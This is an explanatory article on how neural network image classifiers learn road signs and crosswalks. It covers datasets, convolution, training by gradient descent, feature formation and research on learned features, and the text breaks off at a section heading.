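# How neural networks learn to recognise stop signs and crosswalks: features, parameters and encoded meaning

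## The task: pictures, labels and a network's output

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Most image classifiers today are artificial neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, using pictures that people have already labelled with the correct category, until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Carmakers use such networks to find road signs and road markings in camera images.

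A network of this kind can learn to answer "stop sign" for a red octagon and "crosswalk" for white stripes across a road, but it is not obvious what it has learned. It might depend on the colour, the outline, the lettering, or something in the background. The association has to be stored somewhere in the network's adjustable numbers, but no single number represents "stop sign". A more philosophical question is whether anything inside the network means *stop sign*, or means *stop*. To address these questions, we first need to know what the two objects look like, what goes into a network, what comes out, and who decided which answer was right.

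### Two objects on the road

In most countries a stop sign is a red octagon with a white border and the word STOP in white capitals. American highway officials chose the octagon in 1922. They wanted a driver who saw only the back of the sign to know that oncoming traffic had to stop. They also knew that many drivers had trouble reading, which made the shape more important than the word. American stop signs were yellow until 1954 because there was no red that didn't fade.

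Redness, an eight-sided outline and the word STOP are *cues*, meaning visible properties of the thing in the picture. A standard stop sign has all three, which makes it hard to find out which of them a network relies on. Some places use signs that lack one or more of these cues. Mexican signs read ALTO, Brazilian ones PARE and most of those in Quebec ARRÊT, while Israeli signs show a raised hand and no word. Japan's stop sign is a red triangle pointing down. These signs belong to one category because they all tell drivers to stop, though their appearance varies from place to place.

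A crosswalk is harder to define by its appearance. It is painted on a road to show where pedestrians may cross. In the zebra pattern, broad white bars lie parallel to the direction of traffic. Other crosswalks have two thin lines running from kerb to kerb, and a ladder pattern combines the lines with the bars. The number of bars depends on the width of the road. Crosswalks share no lettering or outline, and a car stopped on one can hide half of it.

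### What goes in

A digital picture is a grid of cells called pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel on the face of a stop sign might be (180, 30, 40), and one on the white lettering (240, 240, 240). A colour picture 48 pixels wide and 48 high contains 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 numbers, which are the network's only input.

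For training, each picture needs a *label*, the answer that people have attached to it. A picture together with its label is called a labelled example. People read the label as a word, but the computer uses a number. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, has a list of classes. In the version on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, "stop sign" is twelfth, so its class number is 11, because programmers count from zero. Fire hydrants are 10 and parking meters are 12. The number is only a position in the list and has nothing to do with traffic or stopping.

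How much a label has to specify depends on the task. In *Microsoft COCO*, the paper that introduced the image collection of that name, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) distinguish classification, detection and segmentation. A classifier only has to name what is in the picture, and in road sign research the picture has usually been cropped around the sign beforehand. A detector has to find the object in a whole scene and draw a box around it, which is much harder when the object is small. *SMDDFNet* (2025), a paper on sign detection, describes a German collection of 900 street photographs, 600 for training and 300 for evaluation. Each contains zero to six signs, the smallest of which are 16 pixels across. *Segmentation* means deciding which object or surface each pixel belongs to.

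Segmentation suits crosswalks better than boxes do, because a box around a crosswalk seen from the driver's seat also includes bare road and perhaps a kerb. Lin and colleagues similarly distinguish countable "things", such as a person or a car, from "stuff", such as sky, grass or street, which has no clear boundary. They included only things in COCO, which has a class for stop signs but none for crosswalks.

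### From pixels to a score

The basic part of a network is the *unit*. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and one more number, the *bias*, and passes on the result. Weights and biases are the network's *parameters*. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay fixed. The number a unit passes on is its *activation*, which the network recomputes for each picture.

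In networks for pictures, most of the early work is *convolution*, in which one small block of weights, a filter, slides across the picture and does the same sum at every stop. Take a strip of road three pixels high and seven wide. To keep the arithmetic short, each pixel here has a single brightness value, 1 for dark asphalt and 9 for white paint, and the strip contains one painted bar two pixels wide:

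```
1  1  1  9  9  1  1
1  1  1  9  9  1  1
1  1  1  9  9  1  1
```

The filter has nine weights:

```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

We place the filter over the three leftmost columns, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it, and add the products. The left column contributes −3 and the right column +3, so the sum is 0. When we move the filter one pixel to the right, its right column lies on paint and the sum is 27 − 3 = 24. The third position also gives 24. At the fourth position, the left column lies on paint and the right column on asphalt, so the sum is 3 − 27 = −24. The fifth position gives the same. The row of results is 0, 24, 24, −24, −24.

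Many networks then apply a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. With inputs x, weights w and bias b, the activation is max(0, w₁x₁ + … + w₉x₉ + b). With a bias of zero, the row becomes 0, 24, 24, 0, 0. The two 24s mark the left edge of the painted bar, where dark changes to light. A filter with the signs reversed would mark the right edge. The five results belong to five units that share the same nine weights, so a stripe produces the same response wherever it lies in the picture.

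For a colour picture, the filter has separate weights for red, green and blue, 27 in all for a 3 × 3 filter. Suppose a filter adds the red value of a pixel and subtracts half the green and half the blue. The stop sign pixel above gives 180 − 15 − 20 = 145, and the white lettering gives 240 − 120 − 120 = 0. So the same kind of sum that finds the edge of a stripe can pick out red paint.

A *layer* is a set of units that work side by side on the same input, and a deep network is a stack of layers in which each takes the previous one's activations as its input. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, describe networks that won a contest in recognising German road signs. Each takes a colour picture of 48 × 48 pixels. The first layer slides 100 filters of 7 × 7 pixels across it, which gives 100 maps of activations, each 42 × 42. A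 pooling layer keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block, halving the maps to 21 × 21. Two more rounds, with 150 and then 250 filters, shrink the maps to 3 × 3. A layer of 300 units follows, each connected to all the remaining values, and at the end come 43 units, one for each type of sign. (These networks used an older S-shaped function in place of the ReLU.)

Each of the final units produces a *class score*, which can be any number. A last step called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if there are three classes and a picture scores 5 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "no entry", the probability of "stop" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 148.4 / 158.5, or about 0.94. The probabilities of "yield" and "no entry" are about 0.05 and 0.02. Because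 the probabilities always add up to one, the 43-class network divides all of its probability among 43 road signs even when the photograph shows a cat.

A *feature* is a property of a network's internal activity that responds to some pattern in the input, whereas a cue is a property of the object in the picture. For example, a network's response to "dark on the left, light on the right" is a feature, though hardly anyone asked to describe a crosswalk would mention that pattern. Every driver can see that a stop sign has eight sides, but a given network may have no feature that responds to eight-sidedness, so one has to examine the network to find out. In older engineering usage, a "feature" was a measurement that people designed by hand, such as a count of the edges running in each direction, and this sense still appears in the literature on road signs.

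### Who supplies the answers

The most familiar collection of cropped signs is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who describe it in *Man vs. Computer* (2012), drove around Germany by day in 2010, recorded about ten hours of video, and marked and labelled the signs by hand. Passing one sign gave them 5 to 250 pictures, depending on the speed of the car. Cars pass stop signs slowly, so keeping every picture would have given the collection too many near-identical stop signs. They therefore kept thirty evenly spaced pictures of each physical sign, and dropped any type for which they had fewer than nine usable physical signs. That left 51,840 pictures in 43 classes, showing a little over 1,700 physical signs. They put all thirty pictures of a given sign in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a network could score well by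 training on other pictures of the signs in the test. Researchers still use the collection. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) includes it among its tests, but gives the total as 51,839 pictures.

To build COCO, Lin and colleagues gathered 328,000 photographs of ordinary scenes, many of them by amateurs. They drew up the list of categories partly by asking children aged four to eight to name everything they saw. The paper has 91 categories, of which COCO has released 80. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, did the labelling. Eight workers looked at each picture and said which categories were present. If even one of them chose a category, it went on to the next stage, where other workers marked every instance with a cross. One worker then traced the outline of each instance, and three to five others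 judged the tracing. Only about one worker in three passed the exercise that qualified them to trace. A "stop sign" label in COCO therefore depends on several human judgements, any of which could be wrong. Stop signs are not common in COCO either. *How are Drivers' Stress Levels and Emotions Associated with the Driving Context?* (2022) used 1,734 stop sign pictures from COCO to train a detector, while COCO's whole training set has 118,287 pictures.

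Some signs resist labelling altogether. In *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), a collection of street pictures from around the world, the fully annotated part has boxes around 257,543 signs. Only 82,724 of those boxes carry one of the 313 class labels, and a slightly larger number, 85,122, count as ambiguous. (For crosswalks there is yet another source of labels, the web users who click on squares to get past a reCAPTCHA test.)

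### People against networks

The German benchmark is best known for a contest that machines won at a 2011 conference. Stallkamp and colleagues compared the teams' results with those of people who classified the same cropped pictures, aided by enlarged and contrast-enhanced copies. To measure average human performance, the organisers had 32 people each classify 400 pictures. To measure the best individual performance, they tested eight people on 500 pictures and had the top scorer classify all 12,630 test pictures over several sittings.

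| Contestant | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Committee of convolutional networks (Cireşan's team) | 99.46% |
| Best individual person | 99.22% |
| Average person | 98.84% |
| Single convolutional network working at several scales | 98.31% |
| Random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) | 96.14% |
| Simple linear classifier on hand-designed measurements | 95.68% |

The winning entry was a committee of 25 networks whose outputs the team averaged. Cireşan and colleagues report that people made twice as many errors as the committee, which is true of the average person. The best person made about thirty more errors than the committee on the 12,630 pictures, a statistically significant but not large difference, but still beat every other program in the contest. The committee's probabilities also helped identify its mistakes, all but one of which were among the 6.67% of pictures where its top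 probability fell below 0.94.

Over 70% of the best individual's errors were on speed limit signs, mostly in small pictures with blurred digits. More than 15% of the committee's errors came from one physical sign, a diamond-shaped priority sign, in pictures so overexposed that its yellow centre had washed out. The diamond was still visible, and people generally have no trouble with it. This suggests that the committee relied more on colour than on outline, though the evidence is only one sign. People made no errors on the group of signs with very distinct designs, while the committee got 99.22% right.

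Scores have since come close to 100%. A convolutional network leads the benchmark's own leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Results*, with 99.71%. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) report 99.9% for a more modern network trained on the benchmark's real pictures, but they appear to have used a different data split, so the figure may not be strictly comparable with those of 2012.

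Their paper is mainly about a synthetic collection, and the results on it give some reason not to take 99.9% at face value. Sielemann and colleagues rendered 500 pictures of each of 211 German sign types, 105,500 in all, placing the signs in simulated scenes with varied lighting, shadow and blur. A network trained on photographs of worn signs added dirt and scratches. A classifier trained only on the rendered pictures got about 98% of the real ones right, but the classifier that scored 99.9% on real pictures got only 87% to 89% on rendered ones of the same 43 types. The rendered signs are legible, since a classifier trained on them scores above 99% on new rendered pictures. So part of what the network had learned from the real photographs did not carry over to the rendered ones.

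Sielemann and colleagues also used the rendered pictures to estimate how much the pixels on the sign itself contribute to a network's answer. They estimated 74% for sharp pictures and 58% for pictures with heavy motion blur, with the rest coming from the surroundings. These figures depend on the method used to divide up the contributions.

*Optimized Detection and Classification on GTRSB* (2024) reports that a plain convolutional network recognised 99% of the stop sign pictures in the benchmark's test set, and that 100% of its "stop" labels were correct, after rounding. But at thirty pictures per sign, the 270 stop sign pictures in the test set show only nine different signs, all German and all filmed in daylight.

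In February 2020 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, gave a talk about the kinds of stop sign that the nine leave out. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, an account of the talk in the newsletter The Batch, describes signs that hang from the sides of school buses, signs that construction workers wave by hand, and signs partly hidden by leaves. Tesla's engineers noticed that the boxes their system drew around partly hidden signs flickered, which showed that it had trouble with them. They trained a detector for hidden stop signs on the few pictures they had and sent it to customers' cars to find similar pictures. The cars sent back tens of thousands of new examples, which the engineers used to improve the system.

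Karpathy's list also includes stop signs paired with other signs. If a collection has only one stop sign class, a stop sign with a plate exempting right turns gets the same class number as one without, although the plate lets drivers turn right without stopping.

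## How training ties a visible cue to a label

The new pictures from Tesla's cars could improve the detector only by changing its weights and biases. These parameters usually start as random numbers. Training compares the network's output for a picture with the picture's label, then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to the label.

### Loss, gradient and update

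The *loss* is a number that measures how far the output is from the label. Classifiers generally use the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct class. If a network shown a stop sign assigns "stop sign" a probability of 0.94, the loss is 0.06. If it assigns 0.05, the loss is 3.0, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a small error.

The *gradient* is a list with one number for each parameter: the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and the others stayed put. Training moves each parameter the opposite way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

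θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L

where θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. They point out that nothing in this procedure is hidden, since a researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss. The difficulty is in working out what millions of small steps add up to.

For the last layer the rule becomes very simple. Take one unit that has to answer yes or no to "is this a stop sign?" Its score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and the probability of "yes" is p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), which is what softmax gives for two classes if the score for "no" stays at zero. Let the label y be 1 for yes and 0 for no. By calculus, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − y. Raising w₁ by a small amount raises the score by x₁ times that amount, so the slope with respect to w₁ is (p − y)x₁. Moving the other way gives

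change in weight = learning rate × (label − predicted probability) × input

The bias follows the same rule, with an input that is always 1. If an input is zero, its weight doesn't change, because that weight contributed nothing to the score. If the prediction is nearly right, no weight changes much.

With more than two classes, the rule applies to each class separately. In the earlier softmax example, if the picture shows a stop sign, the label minus the probability is 0.064 for "stop", −0.047 for "yield" and −0.017 for "no entry". The weights for "stop" go up on every active input, and the weights for the other two classes go down.

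### Three road signs

Suppose earlier layers supply two inputs, "red" and "octagonal", each either 1 or 0. The training set has three pictures: a stop sign, a round red no-entry sign and a blue parking sign. The learning rate is 1 and all weights start at 0, so every score is 0 and every probability is 0.5.

| Picture | Red | Octagonal | Label | Label − probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
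| No-entry sign | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Parking sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each step adds up the changes from all three pictures. The weight on "red" stays at 0 because the +0.5 from the stop sign and the −0.5 from the no-entry sign cancel. The weight on "octagonal" rises by 0.5 because of the stop sign, and the other two pictures don't change it because their "octagonal" input is zero. The bias changes by 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5.

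In the second step, the stop sign scores 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its probability is still 0.5. The other two signs each score −0.5, which gives each a probability of 0.38. The weight for "red" rises by 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.12, the weight for "octagonal" rises by another 0.5, and the bias falls to −0.76.

| | Red | Octagonal | Bias | "Stop sign" probability: stop, no-entry, parking | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
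| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.08 |
| After step one | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.38 | 1.64 |
| After step two | 0.12 | 1.00 | −0.76 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.32 | 1.34 |

The small weight on "red" comes from unequal errors. After step one, the network's error is already smaller on the no-entry sign than on the stop sign, so the upward change to the weight is larger than the downward one. With more steps, the weight on "red" levels off near 0.69 while the weight on "octagonal" keeps growing.

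Without the no-entry sign in the training set, "red" and "octagonal" are either both 1 or both 0 in each of the two remaining pictures. The rule multiplies the same errors by the same inputs, so the two weights are equal after every step. After one step both are 0.5 and the bias is 0. The network then gives the no-entry sign a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability of being a stop sign. A blue octagon would get the same probability. Further training on the two pictures barely helps, as the probability eventually settles near 59%.

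The network has made no mistake on the pictures it trained on. Either the colour red or the eight sides is enough to tell a stop sign from a parking sign. Nothing in the rule refers to what makes a sign a stop sign. Training finds whatever separates the examples supplied, and the counterexamples determine which cue gets the weight. If the third picture had been a blue octagon labelled "no", the weights after the first step would have been reversed, with 0.5 on "red" and 0 on "octagonal".

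Likewise, if the only pictures without crosswalks show bare asphalt, white paint separates the two groups as well as parallel bars do. Adding pictures of lane arrows and stop lines, labelled "no", would reduce the weight on white paint in general.

In real collections, many cues always appear together. The German benchmark includes no-entry signs, but it has no octagon without the word STOP, so its labels give no reason to prefer the outline to the lettering. How much each cue adds to the score then depends on the starting weights and on how strongly each detector responds. In the two-picture example, suppose the red detector puts out 2 instead of 1 for a red sign. After one step its weight is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and it adds 2 × 1 = 2 to the score of a stop sign, while "octagonal" still adds 0.5, so doubling the response quadruples the contribution. This is one reason to expect networks to favour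 cues that their early layers pick up easily, though experiments are needed to show which cues they do favour.

### How the error reaches the earlier layers

The example assumed that detectors for "red" and "octagonal" already existed. In a real network these would be units in earlier layers, and no one labels pictures with the correct activations for them. *Backpropagation* makes such labels unnecessary by using the error at the output to compute how much a change in each earlier activation would have lowered the loss.

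The network first computes its output in the usual way and keeps all the activations. The error at the output is again the label minus the probability. To get the error signal for a unit one layer down, the procedure multiplies the output error by the weight connecting that unit to the output. If the unit feeds several units above it, the procedure adds up the products. If a ReLU has set the unit's activation to zero, the signal is zero too. The unit's own weights then change by the familiar rule, with its error signal in place of the output error:

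change in weight = learning rate × error signal × input

The same calculation then passes the signal down another layer, until it reaches the layer that takes in the pixels.

A red detector might begin as a unit that takes in a pixel's red, green and blue values, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a starting weight of 0.1 on each. Suppose it connects to the "stop sign" score with a weight of 0.5. A stop sign's pixel is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and a parking sign's is (0.1, 0.3, 0.7), so the unit's responses are 0.10 and 0.11, which hardly distinguish the two. If the network gives each picture a probability of about 0.5 of being a stop sign, the output errors are +0.5 for the stop sign and −0.5 for the parking sign. Multiplying these by the connection weight of 0.5 gives the unit's error signals, +0.25 and −0.25.

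With a learning rate of 1, the stop sign changes the three weights by 0.25 × (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and the parking sign changes them by −0.25 × (0.1, 0.3, 0.7). The total change is (0.15, −0.05, −0.125), and the new weights are 0.25, 0.05 and −0.025. In one step, the unit has gone from weighting its three inputs equally to roughly detecting red, with a response of 0.175 to the stop sign and about 0.02 to the parking sign.

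If the unit had started with a weight of −0.5 to the output, all the changes would have had the opposite sign, and the unit would have become a detector of blue that counts against "stop sign". So the random starting weights influence what each unit comes to detect. They also can't all be zero, as they were in the one-layer example. With zero weights to the output, the error signals to earlier layers would be zero, so those layers would not change on the first step. Units that started identical would also stay identical, because they would receive identical signals.

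Corner detectors arise in the same way, again largely because of counterexamples. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so the change to those weights is the sum of the contributions from all the patches it covers. A stop sign and a no-entry sign both have many plain red patches. When one picture produces a positive error and the other a negative one, the contributions from these patches largely cancel. The corners of the octagon have no equivalent on the round sign, so their contribution remains. Over many steps, filters that respond slightly more to such corners come to respond more strongly, and their weights in later layers grow.

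In *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Lyu, Wu and Du (2025) list three drawbacks of backpropagation. The computer has to keep intermediate results in memory until the backward pass is over. The error signal can also shrink or grow too large as it travels back, because every layer multiplies it. A factor of 0.5 per layer, for example, leaves about a thousandth of the signal after ten layers. Finally, brains do not appear to have a central mechanism for distributing such a signal. Lyu and colleagues instead train each layer with its own temporary classifier, so that the label acts on the layer directly. They report accuracy comparable to ordinary training, and they also apply the method to road signs. If that holds up more widely, useful features depend on the label reaching every layer in some form, and backpropagation is one way to achieve this.

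### The order in which features form

A network probably learns edges before octagons, since an octagon detector needs edges to build on. Lyu and colleagues found something like this in ordinary training. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, for 1,000 *epochs* (passes through the training set). At several points they estimated how much information each layer's activations shared with those of the finished network. The layers near the input came close to their final state quickly, while the deeper ones approached it gradually. A second method, which plotted the layers of VGG-16 as points on a map, showed the deep layers still moving long after the shallow and middle ones had mostly stopped.

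These are measurements of whole layers, and a layer could settle overall while individual features appeared and disappeared. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tried to follow single features. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into square patches and mixes information among all of them at each layer. An extra vector, the CLS token, passes through the layers with the patches, and the classifier uses it as a summary of the picture. Järve and colleagues trained a small 12-layer transformer for 300 epochs on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and saved copies of the network during training. It reached 72.55% accuracy.

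The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer at each saved epoch. This second network rewrites the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, here 960 directions, each treated as a candidate feature. To find a feature at another epoch or layer, they ranked the same pictures by how strongly the feature responded to them, then correlated that ranking with the ranking from each possible match. They looked for matches both by applying the original autoencoder to the other activations and by searching the autoencoder trained on those activations, and kept the higher correlation.

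From these correlations they calculated three main quantities:

- *Drift* is the change in a feature's average layer between the start and the end of its active life. A drift of more than one layer counts as migration, provided that the feature isn't spread thinly over many layers.
- *Stability* is the share of its active life that a feature spends within one layer of its main position. A stable feature has a share of at least 70% and a drift of less than half a layer.
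- *Lifetime* is the number of epochs between a feature's appearance and its disappearance.

Features migrated mostly early in training and mostly towards the input. Where migration was strongest, they moved about two and a half layers on average. No more than about 4% of features moved towards deeper layers at any epoch and layer. The deeper layers stabilised earlier and more thoroughly than the shallow ones, nearly the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues saw. Yet some features in the early layers lasted a long time even though they shifted position.

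Järve and colleagues also counted the features that responded mainly to one class, which they defined as responding less than half as strongly to any other class.

| Epoch | Class-specific features | All active features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 825 | 8% |
| 100 | 259 | 959 | 27% |
| 200 | 401 | 1,308 | 31% |
| 300 | 461 | 1,406 | 33% |

Most of the rise in the share came in the first hundred epochs. General features appeared before class-specific ones, as intuition would suggest, but the layers did not settle in the intuitive order.

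The disagreement about layers may have several causes. The networks differ in kind, and one method measures whole layers while the other measures separate features. The training recipe may also matter. Järve and colleagues used a learning rate that shrinks by a factor of 0.75 from layer to layer. This technique usually gives the smallest rates to the layers nearest the input, so the first of twelve layers would have about 4% of the last layer's rate. That alone might make deep layers settle sooner. Järve and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and testing it would require a run with equal learning rates.

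They are cautious about the autoencoders themselves. They call the entries "candidate" features because autoencoders can split one feature into several, blend several into one, or give different results when retrained, and they did not repeat the training with different random starts. The method also misses anything that is not a direction in the activations. One of their results shows how the tool can shape the finding. On ImageNet-1k, features in the deeper layers responded to more classes than features in the shallow layers did, while on a smaller collection with ten classes it was the other way round. Järve and colleagues suggest that a list of 960 entries is simply too short to give each of 1,000 classes its own. (ImageNet-1k has a class for street signs but none for stop signs, so the study cannot say when a stop sign feature would appear.)

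### Why some features form and not others

The gradient rule specifies how each weight changes at each step, but it does not directly specify which features a deep network will end up with. Simon and colleagues call the present understanding of such matters "primitive", though they think a proper theory is on its way. One regularity they cite as evidence is the *neural feature ansatz*. An ansatz is a form that one assumes and then checks against results.

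It compares two tables of numbers. The first measures which inputs matter to the network's output. Change one pixel slightly and the output changes by some amount. The gradient of the output with respect to the picture lists this sensitivity for every pixel. (In training, by contrast, the gradient is that of the loss with respect to the weights.) Multiplying every pair of entries in the list gives a square table, and averaging the tables over all n training pictures gives the *average gradient outer product*:

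AGOP = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The diagonal of this table contains the average squared sensitivity to each pixel, which *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes as the input's "importance". The second table, WᵀW, is calculated from the first layer's weights alone. Each entry is the product of a unit's weights on two pixels, summed over all units, so the diagonal contains the total squared weight on each pixel.

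Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* that these two tables are proportional in a trained network. They made the same claim for deeper layers, with the activations entering the layer in place of the pixels. If so, a layer comes to put its weight on the inputs that most affect the answer. This is trivially true for the three road signs because there is only one unit, so the sensitivity of its score to each input is the weight on that input. After step two, both tables have 0.015 and 0.12 in the first row and 0.12 and 1.00 in the second. A match would be informative in a deep network, where the sensitivity depends on all the layers but WᵀW uses only one.

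Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to recognise neckties, smiles and other attributes in photographs of celebrities. In four such tasks, the two tables for the first layer matched closely, with correlations between 0.970 and 0.998. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. The researchers also trained two networks to detect glasses, freezing the first layer of one at random values. Both fitted the training pictures equally well, but the one that could change its first layer made far fewer errors on new pictures, and its weights had become concentrated on the pixels where glasses appear. The version of the work published in 2024 extended the tests to convolutional networks and transformers, according to *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025).

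A further experiment suggests that the table of sensitivities can produce some feature learning by itself. Radhakrishnan and colleagues took a kernel machine, an older kind of program that predicts from the similarity between examples and does not learn features. Without using backpropagation, they repeatedly trained it, computed its average gradient outer product, and used that table to rescale the inputs for the next round of training. On twelve of the celebrity tasks, the main direction it found had a correlation above 0.99 with the one in a neural network's first layer. On the 121 tabular tasks, its average accuracy was 85.4%, against 83.8% for the same kind of machine without the rescaling.

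The ansatz also fits an experiment whose training pictures included no equivalent of the no-entry sign. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the corner of pictures of trucks and planes, gold for trucks and black for planes. The star's colour always matched the vehicle, and the first-layer weights became concentrated on the star. In a variant with only 553 training pictures, the network classified nearly all of them correctly when its accuracy on new pictures was only about 80%. With further training, its weight on the star grew and its accuracy on new pictures rose to 99.38%. A network can therefore fit its training set before it has formed the feature it will eventually use.

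The reason the two tables should match is clearest when a network trains on one picture x and its first-layer weights start at zero. Each update multiplies an error signal by the input, so it adds some multiple of x to each unit's weights. Every unit's weights are therefore multiples of x, as is the sensitivity of the output, so both tables are multiples of xxᵀ. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the match in a few such restricted settings, but not for a deep network trained in the ordinary way on many pictures.

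Later work has found limits. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the match is typically high but not perfect, and that it varies with the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Tansley and colleagues proved that in networks without ReLUs or similar steps, under suitable starting conditions, WᵀW equals the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of layers. So the proportionality has to allow for a power that changes with depth. They also constructed a small ReLU network for which no power works. It has two units, each with a weight on one input only, so WᵀW has zeros off the diagonal. But both units are active at once for a quarter of the inputs, and this leaves the other table with off-diagonal entries that no power can remove. (Adding spare units can restore the match in this case.)

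*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) describes a milder failure. In its experiments, the main directions of the average gradient outer product lined up well with the directions that mattered for the task. Those task directions held 83% to 90% of the outer product's total, but only 29% to 50% of the squared weight. Taking a square root, as many versions of the ansatz do, would narrow this gap, but the paper does not test whether the gap would close.

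The most thorough criticism comes from Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, who call the ansatz an educated guess and derive a replacement from the gradient rule. They assume *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When training has converged, the changes due to the data must exactly cancel the shrinkage. For a single unit like the one in the road sign example, this means

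w = (1/nλ) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where λ is the strength of the decay. The final weights are a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the error that remains on it. The theorem extends this to any layer that multiplies its inputs by weights. In tests on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, it generally matched the finished weights more closely than the ansatz did.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed an artificial case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. Nearly all the training examples are identical, and their output depends on only two of the four inputs. The very few other examples involve the remaining two inputs, which have a much stronger effect. The average gradient outer product mostly reflects the common example, while fitting the rare ones takes most of the network's weight. The similarity between the tables was below 0.07 for the ansatz, compared with 0.994 for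 the theorem. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the ansatz usually holds. The theorem, however, describes a network whose weights have stopped changing. It matches the weights poorly for most of training, so it does little to explain how features develop.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how features develop in networks that start with very small weights and train one layer at a time. It shows that two quantities govern how a unit's weights change early in training. The first is the average of the label times the layer's inputs, which is essentially what the first step of the road sign example computed. The second is the average of the label times the products of pairs of inputs, which picks out combinations of inputs that go with the label. Each layer therefore selects features that are simple in terms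 of the layer below and correlate with the label. A feature becomes learnable once its correlation stands out from the noise in the training set, so subtler features need more examples.

On this account, depth helps because a shape that is complex in terms of pixels can be simple in terms of an earlier layer's features. A single pixel is usually little help in telling whether a shape has eight sides, but once a layer has detectors for edges at different angles, an octagon is a fairly simple combination of them. Dandi and colleagues based a training procedure without backpropagation on this idea and tested it on sorting CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and vehicles. With few pictures and little training time, it did better than gradient descent applied layer by layer. They present it as a simplified model of how training begins, and the approximation behind it holds only for small starting weights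 and early steps.

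## Features: what a trained network responds to, from edges to whole signs

If each layer combines simple features from the layer below, a trained network should contain edge detectors near the input and something like sign detectors near the output. Researchers have looked for these detectors by examining trained networks one unit at a time, which requires a more exact definition of a feature.

### Features, units and concepts

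Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a function that takes in a picture and returns one number. The features they study are weighted sums of the activations in a single layer:

f(x) = v₁a₁(x) + v₂a₂(x) + … + vₙaₙ(x)

Here x is the picture, a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the layer's n units, and the fixed list of weights v₁ to vₙ is a *direction*. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the feature is the activation of one unit. If two weights are 0.5 and the rest are 0, the feature is the average of two units' activations.

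Any list of weights, even a random one, gives a feature in this sense. Olah and colleagues therefore reserve the term *meaningful feature* for one that responds, perhaps imperfectly, to a property people can describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

A *concept* is an idea that people have, such as "red" or "octagon", and it applies to many things besides signs. The red paint on a stop sign is a cue. A unit is a part of the network, whether or not it does anything useful. If we call a unit a red detector, we are claiming that its activation follows the concept "red", and this claim can be false.

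In a convolutional network, all the units that share one filter form a *channel*, which researchers usually study as a whole.

### From edges to objects

Much of this research uses InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its first layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures. The first layer of most networks trained on photographs develops *Gabor filters*, each of which responds to light and dark bands at a particular angle. The three-column filter that found the edge of a crosswalk bar is similar but cruder.

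A few layers later, InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Deeper still there are units for parts of objects, such as wheels, windows and snouts, and then units for whole dog heads and cars. The last layers connect these to the classes. (This is the order of the layers in the finished network, not the order in which features form during training.)

### How to find out what a unit responds to

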